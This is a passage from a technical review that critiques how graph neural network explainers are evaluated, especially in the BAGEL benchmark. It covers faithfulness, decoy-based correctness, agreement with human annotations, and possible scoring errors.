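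On GIN, all the methods have a sufficiency between 0.21 and 0.26. GIN may respond similarly to any shortened review, whichever words remain. Scores for randomly chosen words would test this, but BAGEL doesn't include them. Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between explainers, because models differ in their decision boundaries and output scales, as *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) points out.

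GNNExplainer clearly beat the gradient methods on the citation graphs but does badly here. Rathee and colleagues suggest this is because it learns its node and feature masks together, and the node mask may not work alone. Rescoring GNNExplainer with the feature mask switched off would test this directly. If joint learning is the cause, the scores should improve a lot on GCN, GAT and APPNP. The explanation would still have to account for GIN, where the jointly learned masks do as well as the others.

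There is also some evidence that GNNExplainer's choice of edges can be unreliable even without a feature mask. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ran it with only the edge mask, restarting it five times on each graph. The restarts often produced weakly correlated edge rankings.

### Combining the two scores

Many papers call comprehensiveness Fidelity+ and sufficiency Fidelity−, and some combine the two into a single faithfulness score. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, where they tested twelve explainers on eight types of GNN and six datasets.

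A common formula for this, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls the characterization score, is the harmonic mean of comprehensiveness $C$ and one minus sufficiency $S$:

$$\frac{2\,C\,(1-S)}{C + (1-S)}.$$

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) instead computes $C - S$ and averages it over several explanation sizes. With BAGEL's GCN, subtraction gives Integrated Gradients and GradCAM the same score, 0.27, but the harmonic mean gives them 0.53 and 0.45, respectively. A combined score also doesn't show whether an explanation fails because it is insufficient or because the graph contains other evidence for the same prediction.

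### Unfamiliar graphs

The main objection to both measures is that a graph with parts cut out may be unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the input is strange, not because the missing part was important. Tai and colleagues raise the same objection to fidelity scores in general, arguing that a low score may mean only that the model generalises poorly to altered graphs.

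Movie Reviews is highly vulnerable to this problem. The model trains on reviews of about 500 words, but the smallest explanations contain about five words, which become isolated nodes if they come from different parts of the review.

The meaning of removal is also unclear. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, and the test removes two of the links. The remaining message has a weight of 1 if the model recomputes the average, but keeps its weight of 1/3 if the test leaves the links in place and sets their messages to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two procedures always agree for GIN, which adds up messages without normalising them, but can differ for GCN and GATv2, a variant of GAT. They built one Integrated Gradients ranking with each procedure and scored both rankings under both. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and model, each ranking scored better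 than the other under the procedure used to build it.

GNNExplainer does badly in BAGEL on every model except GIN, and a mismatch between its mask and BAGEL's test might contribute to this. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, GNNExplainer's mask weakens messages after normalisation, whereas BAGEL removes nodes outright. If BAGEL used a similar implementation, the mismatch would affect GCN, GAT and APPNP but not GIN. The evidence is only suggestive. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice of procedure clearly changed the score of a fixed GNNExplainer ranking in seven of the eleven combinations, but not always in the same direction.

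### Two tests on molecules

Two Delft bachelor's theses that Khosla co-supervised show how the measures can fail. Both use Integrated Gradients and a GNN designed for molecules.

In *Evaluating GNN Explainer Faithfulness in Molecular Property Prediction Using Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency*, Pajari (2024) trained the model to detect benzene rings and compared Integrated Gradients with random explanations on 600 molecules. Average sufficiency, taken as an absolute value, was 0.045 for Integrated Gradients and 0.050 for the random explanations. Comprehensiveness, measured as a share of the original prediction, separated them a little better, at 0.095 and 0.049. But the model accepts only chemically valid molecules, and removing the explanation often left no valid molecule, so Pajari could calculate this comprehensiveness score for only 60% of the Integrated Gradients explanations.

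The model was weak. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two classes, was 0.845 after one round of training, against a published 1.000, and fell to 0.5 after ten rounds. Its predictions also barely varied. It gave one molecule with two benzene rings a probability of 0.537, and the two rings alone 0.589. The rings are the ideal explanation, but their sufficiency is −0.052, slightly further from zero than the average for random explanations. Sufficiency cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones when a model gives nearly the same output for every input, so this result is weak evidence of how the measure would perform with a better model.

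Stols (2024), in *Influence of molecular structures on graph neural network explainers' performance*, had a much better model, with an AUC of 0.99 at detecting three-membered rings, and still ran into trouble. The model often gave small, unfamiliar fragments a probability of around 0.5. A molecule with a ring then has a sufficiency of about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one without a ring about 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If a share $p$ of the molecules have rings, the average is

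$$0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.5,$$

whatever the explanations contain. This formula comes close to the published scores:

| Molecules | Share with a three-membered ring | Predicted sufficiency | Actual sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| With benzene rings | 0.31 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Without benzene rings | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| With halogens | 0.11 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Without halogens | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

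Comprehensiveness also followed the share of positive molecules. Stols suggests balancing the samples or using only positive molecules. Another solution is to track the class the model originally predicted, as *FSX* (2026) does when it uses these measures to evaluate a new explainer. The share of positive molecules would then matter much less. But if the model still gave every fragment 0.5, sufficiency would be about 0.5 for all molecules, and every explanation would look equally bad.

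### Proposed remedies

Some methods keep the altered graphs closer to the training data or prepare the model for them. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng et al., 2023) shows analytically that the usual scores can conflict with a formal definition of a good explanation when removal shifts the data, and proposes a class of measures that resist the shift. Di Mauro and colleagues describe this work and its successor, *F-Fidelity* (2024), as randomising the evaluation or fine-tuning the model for it. GInX-Eval (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) retrains the model on the altered graphs. The graphs are then no longer outside its training data, but the score describes a new model, which may rely on different evidence from the original.

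*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaces the atoms that an explainer selects in a molecule with plausible fragments instead of deleting them. One version, CReM, uses only fragments that appear in the same surroundings in a chemical database. The score is how often the prediction moves in the direction the explainer implied, with 50% expected by chance.

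Which explainer scored higher depended on the method of masking. On a dataset about inhibiting the enzyme CYP3A4, Integrated Gradients scored 84% and GradCAM 79% when masking set the selected atoms' features to zero. With CReM replacements, Integrated Gradients fell to 56% and GradCAM only to 72%. But realistic replacements aren't always available. In a separate test on pairs of molecules, CReM produced valid results for only 65%. RDT-Fidelity also deletes nothing, and Pajari recommends investigating it for molecules, but its random features may not be chemically plausible.

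Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train a new model with a penalty for relying on nodes outside the explanation, instead of removing parts of the graph. They then measure how much the model's accuracy improves on data unlike the training set. Across 11,200 trained models, known correct explanations usually improved this accuracy. However, each published score is the largest improvement across the available test sets, which makes gains look more consistent than they are. Many explainers scored exactly zero on artificial graphs containing triangles, because the procedure reduced their explanations to a three-node path that matched every node and left nothing to penalise. The score also measures whether an explanation captures the real causes of the label, so an explainer that correctly revealed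 a model's reliance on a misleading shortcut would score badly.

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) still deletes edges, but adds the random comparison that BAGEL lacks. It removes edges in the order the explainer ranks them, and separately in random orders, until the prediction changes or 100 edges have been removed. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the model's output more than a random order does. Both graphs have lost the same number of edges at each step, so some of the effect of their being unfamiliar to the model should cancel out. A random ranking would score about 0.5, or somewhat lower where ties are common, because ties count against the explainer.

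On node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.54 for edges, against 0.86 for GradInput and 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. In the equivalent test for features, which substitutes values instead of deleting anything, it scored 0.90, close to the other two methods' 0.94. In BAGEL, GNNExplainer also does much better when the test randomises features than when it removes words. Other researchers cannot easily check Nerini and colleagues' results, because the software is proprietary and only selected pieces of code are available on request.

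## Agreement with planted edges and with human annotations

Correctness and plausibility both compare an explanation with a reference answer. According to Tortorella (2025), graph explainers are usually evaluated this way, by testing whether they recover the correct explanations annotated in a dataset. Getting these annotations is difficult, and Funke and colleagues call it a dilemma because there is no way to query a trained model for the reasons behind its predictions.

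### Why a planted pattern can be the wrong answer

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways such comparisons can mislead. The graph may contain more than one pattern that predicts the label, and the model may use one other than the annotated one. The model may be too weak to have learned the pattern. A trivial rule may also be enough to find the answer.

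The five-node "house" that Ying and colleagues attached to random graphs is partly redundant. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the square or the triangle inside the house nearly always leads to the same correct prediction as the whole house. The paper proposes finding the most compact pattern that produces the prediction for each trained model and using that as the reference.

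*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that in most papers introducing an explainer, the methods ranked differently on artificial and real graphs. The one exception used three newly designed artificial benchmarks, so artificial graphs can be informative if well designed. BAGEL instead keeps real graphs and adds evidence that changes a prediction.

### The decoy test

The correctness test uses Cora and CiteSeer. Rathee and colleagues proceed as follows:

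1. Train a model and list the papers it misclassifies.
2. Link each of these papers to ten training papers that share its true subject. The new links are the decoys.
3. Retrain the model on the altered graph.
4. Keep only the listed papers that the new model classifies correctly.
5. Explain each of these predictions and count the decoys in the explanation.

The decoys work because a GNN mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbours. If a misclassified genetics paper has two physics papers as neighbours, linking it to ten genetics papers will pull its representation towards genetics. *Recall* is the share of the ten decoys that the explanation contains, and *precision* is the share of the explanation made up of decoys. BAGEL scores explanations by their nodes, so finding a decoy apparently means selecting the paper at its other end.

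The retrained models corrected most of the errors:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79 of 88 | 85 of 86 | 6 of 6 | 70 of 73 |
| CiteSeer | 229 of 329 | 301 of 311 | 56 of 56 | 252 of 280 |

In their slides, Rathee and colleagues say this test requires the model to learn the decoys and use them, and the explainer to pick them out. They take a corrected prediction as evidence that the model learned and used the decoys. This is better evidence than a planted house provides, but it isn't proof, because retraining changes every weight in the model and some borderline papers might switch class even without the decoys.

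The decoys also change the graph substantially. For GCN on CiteSeer, ten decoys for each of 329 papers add as many as 3,290 links to a graph that had about 4,550. (BAGEL's figure of 9,104 counts each link in both directions.) A prediction could therefore improve because a paper's old neighbours gained helpful links, or because the model learned different weights from a graph in which papers on the same subject cite each other more often.

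BAGEL doesn't specify whether the misclassified papers come from the training set or the test set, but it's probably the training set. If they were among CiteSeer's 1,000 test papers, GIN would be 94% accurate and GCN only 67%, but GIN is by far the weakest model in BAGEL's ordinary test on CiteSeer. GIN more likely has few misclassified papers because it fits its training set very closely. If the papers do come from the training set, the retraining in step 3 includes their correct labels, and the model may classify some of them correctly by fitting those labels more closely.

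BAGEL does not report two controls that would settle much of this. Retraining on the original graph would show how many errors disappear without decoys. Deleting a paper's decoys after retraining with them would show whether its new prediction depends on them. Even a prediction that depends on the decoys may not need all ten. If three are enough, an explanation containing only those three is sufficient for the prediction but has a recall of 0.3.

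Rathee and colleagues advise using the correctness measure with care, because it isn't always easy to find additions to a graph that change a model's decision. They suggest borrowing methods from adversarial attacks, which alter a graph to manipulate a prediction.

### Which explainers find the decoys

For soft masks, BAGEL takes the 20 highest-scoring nodes. Since there are only ten decoys, a perfect explainer has a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 0.5. These are the recall scores, with an estimate for 20 nodes chosen at random:

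| Explainer | Cora GCN | Cora GAT | Cora GIN | Cora APPNP | CiteSeer GCN | CiteSeer GAT | CiteSeer GIN | CiteSeer APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Zorro | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Grad | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GradInput | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
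| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Random (estimate) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The random scores are not in BAGEL but follow from the size of the computational graphs, which the decoys enlarge considerably. For Cora with GCN, the largest explanations contain 108 nodes on average, apparently almost the whole computational graph, and 20 random nodes out of 108 would include about 0.19 of the decoys. This estimate is slightly too low because random selection finds a larger share of the decoys in small graphs. Averaging paper by paper gives about 0.22, the same as PGM-Explainer's score.

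Zorro chooses the size of its own explanations, so its recall isn't directly comparable to that of other methods. On Cora with GCN it returns 45 nodes, and the same number of randomly chosen nodes would have a recall of about 0.42. With GAT, its recall of 0.83 means that it missed one or two of the ten decoys in a typical explanation. Rathee and colleagues write that it found all ten, since its explanations have 40 nodes and a precision of 0.25, but multiplying these two averages is unreliable here.

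The GIN results on Cora deserve little weight. They come from six papers whose computational graphs are small, about 39 nodes, so random choice finds half the decoys. Zorro's explanations for these papers have 33 nodes on average but contain only 45% of the decoys.

On CiteSeer with GCN, all four gradient methods score well below chance. They could be ranking important nodes too low, or the model could rely on the decoys less than the test assumes. GCN still misclassified 100 papers, so ten helpful links don't always determine its predictions.

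GNNExplainer is first or joint first everywhere except on Cora with APPNP, where Zorro has higher recall but returns 38 nodes. GNNExplainer may have an advantage because it is the only one of the nine explainers that scores edges, and the test adds edges. A more serious problem is that every decoy links the target directly to another node. A rule that fills the 20 places with the target and all its direct neighbours would find all ten decoys for any paper with nine or fewer other links, and CiteSeer papers originally have fewer than three on average. This rule doesn't use the model at all, yet it would probably beat GNNExplainer. BAGEL's test is therefore open to the objection about trivial answers that Faber and colleagues raised against planted patterns.

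The published F1 scores also contain an error. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. With 20 nodes and ten decoys, recall is always twice precision, so F1 is always $\frac{4}{3}P$, even after averaging over papers. GNNExplainer's precision on Cora with APPNP is 0.34, which gives an F1 of 0.45, but BAGEL reports 0.58. The correct value removes GNNExplainer's apparent lead over Grad, which also scores 0.45.

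### Turning soft masks into hard ones

Rathee and colleagues repeated the correctness test with a different cut-off. Instead of taking the top 20 nodes, they kept every node whose score was above the mean of the mask. On Cora with GCN, this gave the following results:

| Explainer | Nodes selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 108 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 104 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
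| GradInput | 98 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Grad | 94 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

The explainers become almost indistinguishable because each explanation now includes nearly the whole computational graph. The same happens on CiteSeer, where the explainers select 92 to 111 nodes for every model except GIN. GNNExplainer's precision on Cora with GCN falls from 0.42 to 0.11, although its ranking does not change.

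Rathee and colleagues attribute this to a very low mean. One possible cause is that the code averages over all 2,708 papers in Cora. Papers outside the computational graph score zero, so if 108 papers averaged 0.3, the mean over the whole dataset would be only 0.012. Whatever the cause, the cut-off affects precision here more than the choice of explainer does.

### Agreement with human annotators

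The plausibility test compares explanations of the Movie Reviews models with the passages annotators marked, which average 165 words, about a third of a review.

BAGEL reports two scores, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). For F1, it turns each soft mask into a hard one, again using the mean as the cut-off. It reports the *macro* version, which averages the F1 for finding marked words and the F1 for leaving out unmarked ones. AUPRC needs no cut-off, because the curve plots precision and recall at each point down the ranking of words.

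Each cell gives AUPRC first and F1 second:

| Explainer | GCN | GAT | GIN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.43, 0.54 | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| Grad | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| GradInput | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.37, 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.50 |
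| CAM | 0.54, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.53 |
| GradCAM | 0.67, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.35 | 0.67, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.34 |
| PGM-Explainer | –, 0.42 | –, 0.43 | –, 0.43 | –, 0.43 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.33, the share of marked words. For an average review, selecting between 150 and 265 words at random gives a macro F1 of 0.48 to 0.50, and nearly all the gradient methods score between 0.49 and 0.52. CAM with GCN has the best F1 and is clearly above chance, although the words it ranks highest reproduce the GCN's predictions poorly (sufficiency 0.41).

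Macro F1 also penalises short explanations. PGM-Explainer selects only 25 words and scores 0.42 to 0.43, no better than the roughly 0.44 expected from 25 random words. But even if all 25 words were inside the marked passages, it would score only about 0.55. An explainer that correctly identified the few words that decided a prediction would therefore score lower than CAM.

Rathee and colleagues write that GCN has the best plausibility with all the explainers, but Integrated Gradients and PGM-Explainer both have their lowest F1 on GCN. They also find it surprising that GIN's explanations are about as plausible as those of more accurate models. The scores are so close to chance that the test may be unable to separate the models. Rathee and colleagues caution that a low score may be due to the explainer instead of the model.

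### GradCAM's contradictory scores

GradCAM has the best AUPRC on all four models but the worst, or nearly the worst, F1. Its AUPRC is 0.67 on every model, while CAM's ranges from 0.40 to 0.54. The most likely reason is that GradCAM's masks gave every word in a review the same score. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only inspecting BAGEL's code could confirm it.

If every word has the same score, the only possible selection is the whole review. Recall is then 1 and precision is 165/501, or 0.33. Software that draws precision-recall curves usually adds an end point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. If the code joins the two points with a straight line, as the trapezoid rule does, the area is

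$$\frac{1 + 0.33}{2} \approx 0.67.$$

A mask with no information would therefore beat every real ranking in the table. Under the other common method, which adds up rectangles, the same mask would score only 0.33.

The F1 scores fit this explanation too. When all the values are equal, rounding errors determine whether they fall above or below their mean, so the code selects either every word or none. Macro F1 is about 0.25 for a review with every word selected and 0.40 for one with none. GradCAM's average explanation on GCN has 175 words, which would mean that the code selected all the words in 35% of reviews. The average F1 would then be $0.35 \times 0.25 + 0.65 \times 0.40 \approx 0.35$, close to the published 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.34 or 0.35 for the other three models, within 0.01 of the published scores.

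A small programming error could produce such masks. GradCAM multiplies each word's final representation by an averaged derivative that is the same for every word, so if the code left out the representation, every word would get the same score. The error might affect only the plausibility test. But if the same masks were used in the sufficiency test, GradCAM's top position there would depend on how the code ordered tied words.

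### Benchmarks with known answers

Later benchmarks have tried to make reference answers more reliable. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GraphXAI, a software library that generates artificial graphs designed to avoid redundant patterns, weak models and trivial answers. When a graph has several valid explanations, GraphXAI compares the explainer's output with each and keeps the best match.

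Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, instead used 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with exact rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. For five of the tasks, they also replaced the atoms that matter with carbon to test whether the model used the rule. BAGEL's decoy test has no comparable check. The model's F1 fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, a structure of two joined rings. It fell only to 39.6% on a task with many different warning patterns, so the model probably also used other evidence for that task.

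B-XAIC also tests explainers on molecules that don't contain the pattern, where no atom should stand out. The table gives average scores for explanations of a GIN. When the pattern is present, the score is AUROC, the probability that a relevant atom ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance level. When the pattern is absent, the score is the share of molecules in which the explainer gives no atom an unusually high or low score.

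| Explainer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GradInput | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

GNNExplainer did best in BAGEL's decoy test but is the weakest of these five explainers at locating a pattern in B-XAIC. PGM-Explainer found few of the decoys but does much better than chance on that task. One of many differences between the tasks is that being next to the target doesn't help in B-XAIC, because the model classifies a whole molecule.

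The ranking changes again in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, October 2026), which tested explanations of a GIN on two artificial datasets with planted houses. When the model had to add up the features of the nodes inside a house, GNNExplainer had an AUROC of 0.94 and Integrated Gradients 0.88. When it had to count the houses, GNNExplainer scored 0.72 and Integrated Gradients only 0.22, far worse than chance. Integrated Gradients may have failed because it assigns credit to node features, whereas the number of houses depends on how the nodes are connected.

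Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues call this score "plausibility", although it measures agreement with a planted pattern and involves no human annotators. They also report that GNNExplainer's score on the counting task had a standard deviation of 0.19 over five repetitions with different data splits and newly trained models. BAGEL's tables give no measure of spread, so small differences between explainers may not be repeatable.
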